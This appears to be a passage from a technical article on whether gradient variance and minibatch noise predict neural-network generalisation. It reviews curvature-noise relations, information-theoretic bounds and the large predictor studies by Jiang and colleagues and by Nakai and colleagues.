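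Measurements show that C and H are related but not proportional. Thomas and colleagues found that the two matrices soon became closely aligned during training, although C was larger. Zhang and colleagues compared them direction by direction within single layers of small image networks, and found that C followed a power of H:

Cᵢᵢ ∝ Hᵢᵢ^γ

Here Hᵢᵢ is the curvature in direction i, and Cᵢᵢ is the variance of the minibatch noise in that direction, which is proportional to the gradient variance. For squared error, the exponent γ was between 0.96 and 1.12, so Cᵢᵢ was nearly proportional to Hᵢᵢ. For cross-entropy, γ was between 1.08 and 1.51. With an exponent of 1.5, a direction with 100 times the curvature has 1,000 times the gradient variance, so a few steep directions account for an even larger share of tr(C) than of tr(H).

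Zhang and colleagues explain the power law by pairing each example in one batch with a similar example of the same class in another. The paired examples give a layer slightly different inputs, and a small change to the layer's weights would have the same effect on its output as this difference. The difference between the two examples' gradients is therefore roughly the first example's curvature multiplied by the equivalent change in weights. Averaging the squares of these gradient differences shows that C depends on the average squared curvature of the examples, whereas H is their average curvature.

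Suppose every example has curvature 2 in one direction, while in another direction half have curvature 0 and half have curvature 4. The average curvature is 2 in both directions, but the average squared curvature is 4 in the first and 8 in the second. Gradient variance therefore reflects both the average curvature and how much curvature varies between examples.

With cross-entropy, the examples with the highest curvature tended to be steep in the same directions as the overall loss. To test whether this alignment caused the higher exponent, Zhang and colleagues replaced the largest curvature of each strongly curved example with the average across those examples. The exponent fell towards 1 for cross-entropy but hardly changed for squared error.

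The study compares directions within one layer, not whole networks. The exponents differed between layers and changed with the learning rate and batch size. No fixed formula converts tr(C) into sharpness, so a ranking of networks by gradient variance may differ from a ranking by sharpness.

### How noisy training could leave low gradient variance

Differences in curvature between examples also connect the two hypotheses, because they determine whether SGD can stay at a solution. In the one-weight model of stability, the gradient variance at distance w from a perfect solution is s²w², where s is the standard deviation of the examples' curvatures.

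With a learning rate of 0.1 and a mean curvature of 10, the largest stable s is 100 for batches of 100 and 10 for single examples. At a distance of 0.01, the gradient variance of a stable solution is therefore at most 1 for batches of 100 and 0.01 for single examples. Reducing the batch size a hundredfold thus lowers the limit on gradient variance a hundredfold. The limit on the variance of the minibatch noise is 0.01 in both cases, because this variance is the gradient variance divided by the batch size.

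Real networks may be well below these limits, so noisier updates can coincide with lower gradient variance. Suppose one network trains with batches of 128 and has tr(C) = 128, while another trains with batches of 32 at the same learning rate and has tr(C) = 64. The variance of the minibatch noise is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. If the second network generalises better, the result fits both the hypothesis that minibatch noise helps generalisation and the hypothesis that large gradient variance signals poor generalisation. SGD's implicit penalty, which is proportional to η tr(C)/B, would also favour lower gradient variance in the second network, because smaller batches penalise tr(C) more strongly.

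This account combines results from simplified models. One complication is that a larger η/B also keeps the weights further from the minimum, which raises the gradient variance s²w² by increasing w². Lowering the learning rate at the end of training should remove much of this effect. A good test would be to train networks with different values of η/B to the same training loss and then compare their gradient variance.

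If gradient variance correlates with the generalisation gap only because the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) affects both, then gradient variance should be of little use for predicting which of several networks trained with the same η/B will generalise best.

### Bounds based on information

Some theorems set an upper limit on the expected gap, called a generalisation bound, and several of these bounds contain gradient variance. One family starts from the mutual information I between the training set and the final weights, which measures how much the weights reveal about the particular examples used. The basic bound is

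gap ≤ √(2R²I/N)

where R measures how widely the loss varies between examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, R is at most 0.5. With 50,000 training examples, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires I to be no more than 1,000 natural units, or about 1,400 bits. The weights could then reveal only about 0.03 bits per training example.

Ordinary SGD can produce weights that reveal far more than this, and the mutual information may even be infinite. Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues solved this problem in 2021 with noise that exists only in the proof. They imagine adding random noise of variance σ² to each weight at every step, while the real training run stays the same. The noise hides information about the training set, at the price of an extra term for its effect on the loss. Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, restate the bound, which for a constant learning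 rate is

gap ≤ 2√((2R²/N) · (η²/σ²) · Σ(V + Ψ)) + K

The sum covers all training steps. V is the average squared distance between the batch gradient and the gradient of the expected loss, and for fresh batches it equals tr(C)/B. Ψ measures how much the gradient of the expected loss changes when the imaginary noise moves the weights. K compares how much the noise would raise the loss on the training data and on new data, and is smaller for flatter solutions. More imaginary noise reduces the first part of the bound by hiding more information, but it tends to increase K.

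Wang and Mao removed Ψ, which grows during training as the imaginary noise accumulates, and found the value of σ that minimises the bound. They also assumed that random noise in the final weights doesn't lower the expected loss. For T steps with a constant learning rate, their result is

gap ≤ (3/2) · ((R²η²T/N) · ΣV · tr(H))^(1/3)

The bound depends on both the noise during training and the sharpness at the end. Suppose that R = 1, η = 0.1, tr(H) = 100 and training takes 10,000 steps on 50,000 examples. If V averages 4, as it would for tr(C) = 128 and a batch size of 32, the bound is 30, which is far too large to be informative. Because of the cube root, even reducing V a hundredfold would lower the bound only to about 6.5.

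A bound can still be useful for ranking networks if it rises and falls with the generalisation gap. Wang and Mao trained a small network on handwritten digits and a larger one on CIFAR-10, varying the width and the share of random labels. On a logarithmic scale, their bound followed the trend of the true gap in all four comparisons. The bound and the gap both fell as the networks became wider, a pattern that bounds based on the number of weights can't explain.

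If V and tr(H) stay the same, a larger learning rate η or a smaller batch makes this bound worse, which is the opposite of the first hypothesis. But V and tr(H) also change with these settings. In Wang and Mao's experiments, changing either the learning rate or the batch size moved the training term and the flatness term in opposite directions. The bound is therefore compatible with a benefit from noisy training, but only if the solution becomes flat enough to compensate.

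Their measurements also show why low gradient variance at the end of training doesn't guarantee good generalisation. When some training labels were random, the variance fell while the networks learned useful patterns, rose as they began to memorise the random labels, and fell again as they finished memorising, even though the gap between training and test accuracy kept growing. A network with low gradient variance may therefore have either learned well or memorised its training data.

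Wang and Mao tried to prevent memorisation by shortening the gradient whenever it became longer than it had been a set number of steps earlier. With 20% of the labels replaced at random in both the training and test digits, test accuracy stayed at about 80%, close to the best possible. This result doesn't isolate the effect of variance, because shorter gradients also slow all further learning.

### Adapting the imaginary noise

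The imaginary noise in these bounds has a size fixed in advance. Partohaghighi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise*, allows its covariance Σ to depend on the earlier steps of training, though not on the current batch or later ones. The noise can then be larger in some directions than in others. At each step, the information revealed is at most

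2η²(V + Γ) + a comparison cost

V and Γ play the same roles as V and Ψ in the earlier bound, but both are now weighted by Σ⁻¹, so gradient noise contributes less in directions where the imaginary noise is large.

For example, suppose the batch gradient has variance 127 in one direction and 1 in another. If the imaginary noise has variance 1 in both, the weighted total is 128. Moving some of the noise to the first direction, giving variances of 1.84 and 0.16, reduces the total to about 75. A separate term measures the effect of the noise on the final loss, so the overall bound improves only if the loss isn't too sensitive to the extra noise in the first direction.

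The bound includes a comparison penalty because a covariance based on past gradients can contain information about the training data. The proof compares the imaginary noise with reference noise that can't depend directly on the training set. If the imaginary noise has twice the variance of the reference noise, the penalty for a single weight is ½(2 − 1 − ln 2), or about 0.15 natural units. For a million such weights, it is about 150,000 units at every step, compared with the total of 1,000 in the earlier example. The adaptive bound can therefore be useful for large networks only if the two covariances match very closely.

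Partohaghighi also makes clear that V is the variance of the batch gradient plus the squared distance between the average batch gradient and the gradient of the expected loss. The second term is zero, making V a variance, if the batches are fresh samples from the whole distribution, but it usually isn't zero once a network has trained on its examples for several epochs. For example, a network that has memorised its training set might have a batch-gradient variance of 0.04 and an average training gradient close to zero. If the gradient of the expected loss has length 2, V is about 4.04, and measuring tr(C) on the training data would miss nearly all of it.

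### A bound in which variance has both signs

In the criterion and bounds so far, more gradient variance always means a larger predicted gap or a weaker guarantee, other things being equal. A bound by Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Trajectories are Generalization Indicators*, is different. It adds up contributions from each step of training, and its main term is

(2γD/√N) · Σ (fall in training loss) · √(1 + tr(C)/‖G‖²)

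The ratio under the square root is the gradient noise scale. A step that lowers the training loss adds more to the bound when the gradient is mostly noise. The factor γ reflects the length of the gradient of the expected loss relative to that of the training gradient G. The factor D falls as the training examples become more diverse, so more gradient variance tends to reduce it. The bound also includes a remainder that is small only when the learning rate is small, so the bound is less relevant to the large steps that seem to help in practice.

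For a simple linear model with 100 training examples, Fu and colleagues calculated a bound of 3.62 on a true generalisation gap of 1.49. Two earlier bounds gave 4.04 and 4,417. For deep networks on CIFAR-10, they left out γ and D, which are hard to compute, and tracked the rest of the main term. This remainder followed the gap during training, rose with the share of random labels, and followed the effect of the learning rate when the rate was small. These tests include only the part of the main term in which variance raises the bound.

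The omitted factor D matters a great deal. To define it, split the training examples into two groups at random, add up the gradients in each group, subtract one sum from the other and divide by N. D is the length of G divided by the average length of this difference, at the point in training where that ratio is largest. If a coin toss decides each example's group, the squared length of the difference averages (tr(C) + ‖G‖²)/N. It follows that D is always at least

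√N / √(1 + tr(C)/‖G‖²)

This cancels every factor that multiplies the fall in loss when the noise scale is constant, except 2 and γ. The main term is therefore at least 2γ times the total fall in training loss. Fu and colleagues found that γ was close to 1 early in training and rose later. If a network starts by giving ten classes equal probabilities and ends with almost no training loss, its loss falls by about 2.3, so its bound is at least about 4.6 regardless of the number of training examples.

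When the noise scale changes during training, the effect of more variance depends on when it occurs. Suppose half of the fall in loss happens at a noise scale of 3 and half at 99, and D is at its lower limit, which here is √N/2. The square roots of one plus the noise scale are 2 and 10, which average 6, so the main term is 6γ times the fall in loss. Raising the early noise scale to 15 increases the average to 7 but halves D, so the multiplier falls to 3.5γ. Raising the later noise scale to 399 instead increases the average to 11 and leaves D unchanged, so the multiplier rises to 11γ.

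## How well did gradient noise predict generalisation in the first large test?

In 2019, Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 possible predictors of the generalisation gap on one large collection of networks. They measured gradient variance after the first epoch and again at the end of training. The final measurement is the original evidence for the second hypothesis, that high gradient variance in a trained network predicts a large gap.

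### The 2,187 networks

All the networks were convolutional, meaning they process an image by sliding small filters across it. They differed in seven hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, each with three possible values.

| Hyperparameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128 |
| Dropout probability | 0, 0.25, 0.5 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.01, 0.032, 0.1 (SGD); 0.0001, 0.00032, 0.001 (Adam, RMSProp) |
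| Depth | 2, 4 or 8 blocks of three layers |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum, Adam, RMSProp |
| Weight decay | 0, 0.0001, 0.0005 (0.0003 for RMSProp) |
| Width | 192, 384 or 768 channels per layer |

Weight decay is a penalty on large weights, and RMSProp is a forerunner of Adam. Training one network for each combination gives 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. All used batch normalisation, because without it some couldn't reliably reach a low training loss.

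Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when its cross-entropy on the training images reached 0.01, and left out the fewer than 5% of networks that never reached it. If they had trained every network for the same number of epochs, the fast learners would have fitted the images more closely, and the training loss alone could have predicted much of the generalisation gap. Any measure that follows the training loss, including gradient variance, would then have looked like a good predictor. They used the loss instead of the training error to decide when to stop because the error is noisier and can't distinguish between networks once it reaches zero.

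For a similar reason, they didn't use data augmentation, the random flips and crops that help image classifiers generalise. Networks trained with it often failed to reach a loss of 0.01 but consistently had smaller generalisation gaps, so a measure could have ranked the networks well just by reflecting which ones were trained with augmentation.

The stopping rule wasn't exact, because repeatedly computing the loss over all the training images would have taken too long. The researchers estimated it from 100 random batches instead, so the final losses varied around 0.01. Even with such small differences, higher losses were weakly associated with larger gaps. The differences could also affect gradient variance. If a classifier gives every correct label the same high probability, the variance is roughly proportional to the square of the loss, so a loss 10% above the target raises the variance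 by about 21%.

### Kendall's τ

A useful predictor should rank networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps. Kendall's τ measures how well it does this by comparing every pair of networks. A pair scores +1 if the network with the higher predictor value also has the larger gap, −1 if it has the smaller gap, and 0 if there is a tie. τ is the average score over all pairs.

Suppose three networks have gaps of 10, 12 and 15 percentage points and gradient variances of 1, 3 and 2. The first network has the smallest gap and the lowest variance, so both pairs that include it count as +1. The variances rank the other two networks in the wrong order, so that pair counts as −1. The average is 1/3, and the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + 1/3)/2, or two-thirds.

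### The granulated coefficient Ψ

A measure can achieve a high τ even if it reflects only one hyperparameter. Jiang and colleagues imagined a measure that always predicts a smaller gap for the deeper of two networks and guesses at random if their depths are equal. In their collection, this measure would have a τ of 0.362, because two-thirds of all pairs differ in depth and the deeper network usually had the smaller gap. But it would not explain why two networks of the same depth generalise differently.

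The granulated coefficient Ψ reduces this problem by comparing only networks that differ in one hyperparameter. There are 3⁶ = 729 groups of three networks that differ only in batch size. The coefficient for batch size is the average τ over these groups, and Ψ is the average of the seven coefficients. The imaginary depth measure would score well on one coefficient but about zero on the other six, so its Ψ would be only 0.11.

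*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) objected that the averages used in this method can hide failures. An average coefficient of 0.45 could mean that the measure ranks most groups fairly well, or that it ranks 73% of them perfectly and the other 27% exactly backwards.

### The mutual information test

The third score is an attempt to get closer to cause and effect. For each pair of networks, we can ask whether the first has the higher value of the measure and whether it has the larger gap. The mutual information is how much knowing one answer reduces the uncertainty about the other. Dividing it by the total uncertainty about which network has the larger gap gives a score between 0 and 1. The score rises slowly at first, so a measure that ranks 65.5% of pairs correctly removes only about 7% of the uncertainty if yes and no are equally common for each question.

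Jiang and colleagues then calculated how much the measure helps predict which of two networks generalises better when some hyperparameters of both are already known. They repeated this for different choices of up to two known hyperparameters and kept the lowest score. For example, the number of weights in a network depends only on its depth and width. Counting the weights adds no information once these are known, so the weight count gets a final score of zero.

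The test is stricter than a simple correlation, but it can't prove that a measure influences the gap, because with only two hyperparameters known, the other five can still affect both. Knowing all seven would leave nothing to compare, since each combination has only one network. The score also ignores direction, so a measure that consistently ranks networks backwards can score well. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, nevertheless considered a version of this test more principled than Ψ and used it alone to rank entries in a contest to predict generalisation.

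### The result for final gradient variance

The published formula for gradient variance doesn't specify whether to sum or average the variances of the individual weights, and the choice could change the coefficients for depth and width. Before measuring, Jiang and colleagues folded batch normalisation into the neighbouring weights, which affects the size of the gradients.

The table compares gradient variance with the best sharpness measure and with the field's usual expectations. In the first three columns of figures, a positive number means that networks with a higher value of the measure tended to have a larger gap. In the last column, it means that the usual expectation tended to be right. Those expectations are that the gap is smaller with smaller batches, higher learning rates, more dropout, more weight decay, and deeper or wider networks, and that SGD does better than Adam and Adam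 better than RMSProp.

| Networks differing in | Final variance | Variance after one epoch | Sharpness | Usual expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.452 | 0.071 | 0.570 | 0.652 |
| Dropout | 0.119 | 0.378 | 0.148 | 0.969 |
| Learning rate | 0.427 | 0.376 | 0.762 | 0.733 |
| Depth | 0.141 | −0.517 | 0.824 | 0.909 |
| Optimiser | 0.245 | 0.121 | 0.297 | −0.055 |
| Weight decay | 0.432 | 0.221 | 0.741 | 0.735 |
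| Width | 0.230 | 0.037 | 0.269 | 0.171 |
| Ψ (average of the above) | 0.292 | 0.098 | 0.516 | – |
| τ (all pairs) | 0.311 | 0.070 | 0.484 | – |

The final gradient variance had a τ of 0.311, so it ranked about 66% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. All seven coefficients were positive, which was true of few other measures. Nine measures in the full list had a higher Ψ, but many had a negative Ψ, including several weight-size measures that theory had suggested would rise with the generalisation gap.

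In the mutual information test, the final variance scored 0.071 when no hyperparameters were known and 0.033 in the least favourable case when two were known. Random numbers scored less than 0.001. So the variance carried a little information that no two hyperparameters could account for.

Differences in the final training loss can't fully explain the result either. The loss had a τ of 0.149, about half that of the variance. Among networks that differed only in dropout, the coefficient for the loss had the wrong sign (−0.402), while the coefficient for the variance was slightly positive.

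The last column shows that gradient variance was a worse guide to the gap than the usual expectation for most of the settings tested. Among networks that differed only in batch size, for example, choosing the smallest batch worked better than measuring the variance. The usual expectation also did better for dropout, learning rate, depth and weight decay. The variance did better only for width and choice of optimiser, where the usual expectation was no better than guessing. However, the variance can rank any pair of networks, whereas the usual expectations can't be used to compare a deep network trained with large batches to a shallow one trained with small batches.

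### Both hypotheses in the same data

The batch size and learning rate rows are also relevant to the first hypothesis, that noisier updates lead to better generalisation. Smaller batches and higher learning rates both increase η/B, and they went with smaller generalisation gaps in about 83% and 87% of pairs respectively. An appendix table gives the correlation behind the 83% figure as −0.652 instead of 0.652. The positive sign is more plausible because, among networks that differed only in batch size, those that took more steps to reach a loss of 0.1 had smaller gaps, and small batches usually need more steps.

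In pairs of networks that differed only in batch size, the one with the smaller batch had the smaller generalisation gap 83% of the time, and the one with the lower final gradient variance had it 73% of the time. Leaving ties aside, the network with the smaller batch must also have had the lower variance in at least 83 + 73 − 100 = 56% of pairs. The corresponding minimum for learning rate is 58%. Noisier updates therefore tended to go with lower final gradient variance, as the theories of stability and the implicit gradient penalty suggest. This means both hypotheses can hold in the same set of networks.

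### Sharpness and the noisy oracle

The best predictor in the study was a measure of sharpness. Jiang and colleagues let each weight change by up to a set fraction of its size and searched for the most damaging changes. They then found the largest fraction at which the training error stayed at or below about 10%. The measure is the inverse square of this fraction, so it is higher for sharper solutions, which can withstand only smaller changes. Its τ was 0.484, which means it ranked 74% of pairs correctly.

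Making the changes proportional to each weight seems to have mattered. The proportional measure had a Ψ of 0.516, while a similar measure that allowed the same absolute change to every weight had a Ψ of 0.406. Rescaling a network's layers has little effect on the proportional measure, but it does change gradient variance and common measures of sharpness. The study didn't test a comparable correction for gradient variance.

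To show what a good score looks like, the researchers also ranked the networks by the true gap plus a random error, which they called a noisy oracle. With a typical error of 2 percentage points, the oracle had a Ψ of 0.487 and a τ of 0.714. With an error of 5 points, the scores were 0.256 and 0.438. Even accurate knowledge of the gap gives a modest Ψ because networks that differ in only one hyperparameter often have very similar gaps.

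By this standard, the final gradient variance has a slightly better Ψ than an oracle with an error of 5 points, but a clearly worse τ. If a network has a test error of 15%, only about 50 labelled images are needed to estimate it with a standard error of 5 points, and about 320 for 2 points. Testing every network on the same images would give an even better ranking, because an unusually hard or easy set would affect all the networks similarly. Gradient variance on its own would therefore be worth measuring only where new labelled examples are very scarce.

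### Repeats and a second dataset

Jiang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment five times. On average, the final gradient variance had a τ of 0.252 and a Ψ of 0.221, both lower than the headline figures. It ranked about 63% of pairs correctly instead of 66%. Six of the seven coefficients were also lower on average. The dropout coefficient was 0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.060 between runs, so there was no sign of a relationship. The repeated runs therefore don't support the claim that gradient variance predicts the effect of every hyperparameter, although the other six coefficients remained positive.

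The τ for gradient variance was unusually unstable between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.031, ten times that of the best sharpness measure. One possible reason is that the variance estimates were noisy, perhaps because they came from too few examples. If so, a more careful measurement might have predicted the generalisation gap better.

They also trained a set of networks on SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. Here the final variance ranked only 53% of pairs correctly (τ = 0.059), and its Ψ was 0.131. The coefficient for dropout was negative, at −0.186.

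Gradient variance had a low τ on SVHN because it hardly reflected the effect of depth. Among networks that differed only in depth, the deeper one always had the smaller gap, but the coefficient for gradient variance was only 0.034. This lowered τ more than Ψ, because two-thirds of all pairs differ in depth, while depth makes up only a seventh of Ψ. The best sharpness measure reflected depth almost perfectly and kept a Ψ of 0.517. Jiang and colleagues describe the SVHN results as consistent with those on CIFAR-10. That is fair for sharpness, but the overall scores for gradient variance matched only in sign.

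When training on CIFAR-10 stopped earlier, at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01, τ for the final gradient variance rose to 0.354, but Ψ fell to 0.166. The coefficient for weight decay, one of the strongest in the main experiment, fell from 0.432 to −0.065. So the strength of the relationship depends on how early the variance is measured, even if all the networks being compared stop at the same loss.

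### Gradient variance after one epoch

Gradient variance measured after one epoch was a much weaker predictor, with a τ of 0.070 and a Ψ of 0.098. Over the five repeats, τ averaged −0.025 and Ψ averaged 0.026, both practically zero. The mutual information score was 0.0013, hardly better than for random numbers. On SVHN, τ was 0.122 and Ψ was 0.081.

Depth was responsible for much of the failure on CIFAR-10. Its coefficient was −0.517, so deeper networks tended to have higher gradient variance after one epoch but smaller gaps at the end of training. The other six coefficients averaged 0.20 in the main experiment and 0.13 over the five repeats. For dropout, the early measurement was a better predictor than the final one. This was also true in the repeats, with an average coefficient of 0.362.

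The comparison after one epoch also doesn't have the stopping rule to control for differences in training loss. By then, a network trained with batches of 32 has made four times as many updates as one trained with batches of 128, so their training losses differ, which affects gradient variance. The poor result shows that one early measurement can't rank a varied collection of networks, but it might still rank networks with the same architecture that have reached the same loss.

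### Limits of the study

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only convolutional networks trained to classify images from two datasets. The networks were small compared with those in commercial use, and varying more than seven hyperparameters would have allowed a better test of cause and effect. They describe Ψ as only a small step towards that goal. Leaving out data augmentation also matters in practice, because most image classifiers are trained with it. Later researchers, including Nakai and colleagues, have repeated the test with other networks and on corrupted images.

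## Does the prediction hold under other conditions?

Jiang and colleagues compared networks that had all stopped training at about the same loss. Most people instead train for a set number of epochs, so their networks finish with different losses. Nakai and colleagues repeated the test with a set number of epochs in 2026, and the correlation between final gradient variance and the generalisation gap almost disappeared on ordinary test images.

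### A retest with 100 epochs for every network

Nakai and colleagues trained three types of image classifier on CIFAR-10. One was Network-in-Network (NiN), the type of convolutional network used in the 2019 test. The others were SimpleCNN, a small three-layer network, and ResNetV2-32, a deeper network with skip connections. They varied the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay, and for NiN also the depth and width. Using five random seeds, they completed 12,975 runs.

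On the clean test images, the final gradient variance had an average τ of 0.059 and an average Ψ of −0.014 across the three types of network. It ranked about 53% of pairs correctly, compared with 66% in 2019, when τ was 0.311 and Ψ was 0.292.

The results differed greatly between networks, which the averages don't show. For ResNetV2-32, τ was 0.347, slightly better than in 2019. For NiN it was −0.306, so the network with the higher gradient variance had the smaller gap in about 65% of pairs. The NiN result is more troubling for the second hypothesis, because the pattern first appeared in NiN. Even for ResNetV2-32, Ψ was only 0.067, so the variance was of little use for comparing networks that differed in one hyperparameter.

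The stopping rule is probably the most important difference between the two studies. Jiang and colleagues stopped training when the training loss reached 0.01. In the retest, about a quarter of the runs ended above that level, and the rest could end anywhere below it. Gradient variance falls as the training loss falls, so some of the differences in variance between the retest's networks reflect how closely they fitted their training images.

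A smaller difference is that Jiang and colleagues gave every hyperparameter equal weight when calculating Ψ, while Nakai and colleagues gave more weight to hyperparameters with more groups of networks. Nakai and colleagues also didn't multiply the variance across minibatches by the batch size. If they measured each network with its own training batch size, they would have underestimated the gradient variance of networks trained with large batches. Larger batches usually lead to larger generalisation gaps, so this would push Ψ down. It wouldn't affect comparisons between networks with the same batch size, such as those that differ only in learning rate or weight decay.

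### Was the variance measuring leftover training loss?

The expected relationship between gradient variance and the generalisation gap can reverse when some networks have not fully fit their training data. Suppose one network classifies 80% of its training images and 78% of its test images correctly, while another classifies 100% and 88% correctly. The first has the smaller gap, 2 points against 12, only because it has learned less. It also has the higher training loss, and so probably the higher gradient variance, in which case ranking the networks by gradient variance would wrongly predict that it has the larger gap.

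If this explains the poor result, the training loss should predict generalisation well or badly in the same cases as the gradient variance. Nakai and colleagues included the training loss, measured as the final cross-entropy on the training images, among their 40 measures, so the two can be compared. The table covers clean images. Its learning rate and weight decay columns each compare networks that differ only in the named hyperparameter.

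| Network | Measure | Learning rate | Weight decay | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NiN | Gradient variance | 0.035 | −0.198 | −0.306 | −0.103 |
| NiN | Training loss | −0.071 | −0.337 | −0.412 | −0.179 |
| ResNetV2-32 | Gradient variance | 0.518 | −0.304 | 0.347 | 0.067 |
| ResNetV2-32 | Training loss | 0.434 | −0.388 | 0.267 | −0.031 |
| SimpleCNN | Gradient variance | 0.315 | −0.182 | 0.136 | −0.007 |
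| SimpleCNN | Training loss | 0.160 | −0.239 | −0.025 | −0.078 |
| Average | Gradient variance | 0.289 | −0.228 | 0.059 | −0.014 |
| Average | Training loss | 0.174 | −0.321 | −0.056 | −0.096 |

The two measures rise and fall together. Both did best on ResNetV2-32 and worst on NiN, and both had the wrong sign for weight decay in all three network types.

Weight decay shows how this could happen. It keeps the weights small, which makes the network less confident, so the training loss stays higher and the gradient variance probably does too. But it also tends to shrink the gap. The retest fits this account. Among networks that differed only in weight decay, larger weights tended to go with larger gaps (0.295), and higher training loss with smaller ones (−0.321). Stopping every network at the same loss removes most of this effect, and in the 2019 test the weight decay coefficient for gradient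 variance was strongly positive.

This explanation is an inference from the published scores. Nakai and colleagues didn't report how closely gradient variance and training loss correlate, and two measures can have similar correlations with the gap without being closely related. They adjusted only their calibration measures, which compare a network's confidence with its accuracy, for training loss and training error. Adjusting gradient variance in the same way would test the explanation directly.

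Leftover loss can't fully explain the result, though. If gradient variance depended only on the training loss, the two would rank networks identically and have the same scores. Instead, the variance scored 0.06 to 0.16 higher in all twelve comparisons for individual types of network. So it may contain a little information about the gap that the loss doesn't, in the direction the second hypothesis predicts.

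The retest provides less evidence about the first hypothesis because its tables don't list batch size separately, but its learning rate results give the hypothesis some indirect support. Among networks that differed only in learning rate, those whose weights had moved further from their starting point tended to have smaller generalisation gaps, with a correlation of −0.371 on average and −0.682 for ResNetV2-32. Higher learning rates usually move the weights further, so they probably went with smaller gaps. But a network with a low learning rate also makes less progress in 100 epochs, so this doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

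### Gradient length and flatness give the same answer

Two other measures in the retest scored almost the same as gradient variance. One was the average length of the minibatch gradients. The other was a flatness proxy based on the Fisher matrix, which Nakai and colleagues calculated by averaging the squared minibatch gradients for each weight and adding a constant.

| Measure | NiN τ | ResNetV2-32 τ | SimpleCNN τ | Average Ψ |
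|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final gradient variance | −0.306 | 0.347 | 0.136 | −0.014 |
| Gradient length | −0.350 | 0.344 | 0.128 | −0.000 |
| Flatness proxy | −0.311 | 0.346 | 0.136 | −0.012 |

Near the end of training, minibatch gradients consist almost entirely of noise, so all three measures reflect almost the same quantity and give similar results.

The flatness proxy is not independent evidence that gradient variance reflects sharpness. Measures of how much the loss rises when the weights are perturbed did much better on clean images. The best had an average τ of 0.357, and another had an average Ψ of 0.194.

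Nakai and colleagues also list a variance "during training", but its average τ of 0.041 and Ψ of −0.018 were nearly identical to those of the final variance. Their definition lets it be measured over a chosen set of batches instead, so it isn't a clear test of noise early in training.

Their version of the gradient noise scale behaved differently from the other gradient measures. It had the expected sign for both learning rate (0.109) and weight decay (0.100), but these values were close to zero, as were its average τ (0.084) and its Ψ (0.039). Weights with gradients near zero can dominate this version, so its poor performance is weak evidence about the usual ratio tr(C)/‖G‖².

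### Corrupted and perturbed images

Nakai and colleagues ran the retest mainly to find out which measures predict performance on degraded images. They used two altered versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. CIFAR-10-C contains corrupted images, and CIFAR-10-P contains sequences in which an image changes slightly between frames. In the main comparison, each CIFAR-10-P sequence had 31 frames with random noise in the pixels. The gap is now the training accuracy minus the accuracy on the altered images.

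Gradient variance predicted the generalisation gap better on corrupted and perturbed images than on clean ones. Its average Ψ was 0.175 for corrupted images and 0.241 for perturbed ones. Ψ changed most for NiN, rising from −0.103 on clean images to 0.345 on corrupted images and 0.378 on perturbed ones.

The coefficient for gradient variance changed sign, from −0.228 on clean images to 0.177 on corrupted and 0.197 on perturbed ones. The coefficient for training loss also changed sign, from −0.321 to 0.113 and 0.123. The measures were the same in every case, because Nakai and colleagues computed them from the training images. The weight decay results suggest that the signs changed because weight decay affected the gap differently on altered images, which is a simpler explanation than gradient variance being a measure of robustness. Networks with larger weights tended to have larger gaps on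 clean images but smaller ones on altered images. A measure that is higher in networks with weight decay would therefore look like a bad predictor on clean images and a good one on altered images.

Gradient variance also did somewhat better than training loss on corrupted and perturbed images. Training loss had an average Ψ of 0.077 for corrupted images and 0.131 for perturbed ones. The advantage of gradient variance was about 0.1 in both cases, much the same as on clean images.

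Nakai and colleagues also tested the measures against the drop in accuracy from clean test images to altered ones, which leaves out training accuracy. The average Ψ for gradient variance was 0.136 for corruptions and 0.218 for perturbations. But for ResNetV2-32, Ψ was close to zero in both cases, and τ was −0.311 and −0.249, meaning that the ResNets with higher gradient variance tended to lose less accuracy. On clean images, however, gradient variance had worked better for ResNetV2-32 than for any other network.

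### Choosing one network

The most obvious use of such a measure is choosing one network from many, and a correlation doesn't directly show how well it would do that. Nakai and colleagues tested this use for the gaps on altered images, but not for the gap on clean ones. They formed 26 sets of candidates, each with one type of network and one altered test set, and kept only the runs with a training loss of at most 0.01. From each set, they picked the network with the lowest gradient variance and compared its gap with those of the others.

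They scored each choice by its normalised regret, which is 0 for the network with the smallest gap in the set and 1 for the network with the largest. If the gaps in a set ran from 20 to 40 percentage points, a regret of 0.16 would mean choosing a network with a gap of 23.2 points. The second column of figures shows the result without the limit on training loss. Removing that limit added two sets.

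| Method of choosing | Regret, training loss at most 0.01 | Regret, no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness scaled by distance from the initial weights | 0.132 | 0.071 |
| Lowest final gradient variance | 0.160 | 0.274 |
| Highest validation accuracy | 0.178 | 0.300 |
| Lowest training loss | 0.195 | 0.292 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.478 |
| Lowest gradient noise scale | 0.465 | 0.223 |

With the limit, gradient variance did fairly well, tying for fifth place among the 40 measures. It had a lower regret than validation accuracy, which requires held-out labels. The network it selected was among the best 20% of candidates in 42% of the sets, compared with 20% for a random choice. The figure for validation accuracy was 58%, so its higher regret came from worse choices in the remaining sets.

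Without the 0.01 limit on training loss, gradient variance fell to 15th place. This fits the idea that it predicts generalisation better when the networks have similar training losses. But the limit only sets a maximum, so losses below it could still differ greatly. Nakai and colleagues also did not specify the limit in advance, and its effect on the other measures was inconsistent.

The differences between the better methods are also uncertain. The 95% interval is 0.111 to 0.216 for gradient variance with the limit and 0.122 to 0.275 for training loss. These intervals overlap substantially, so this test doesn't establish that measuring gradient variance is better than picking the network with the lowest loss. The true uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest, because some of the 26 sets contain the same trained networks.

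A network can also do well on the test by having a small gap, even if it is inaccurate. This matters most when the training loss has no limit. Nakai and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their results may not apply to larger datasets, transformers or training with heavy data augmentation.

### The worst setting instead of the average

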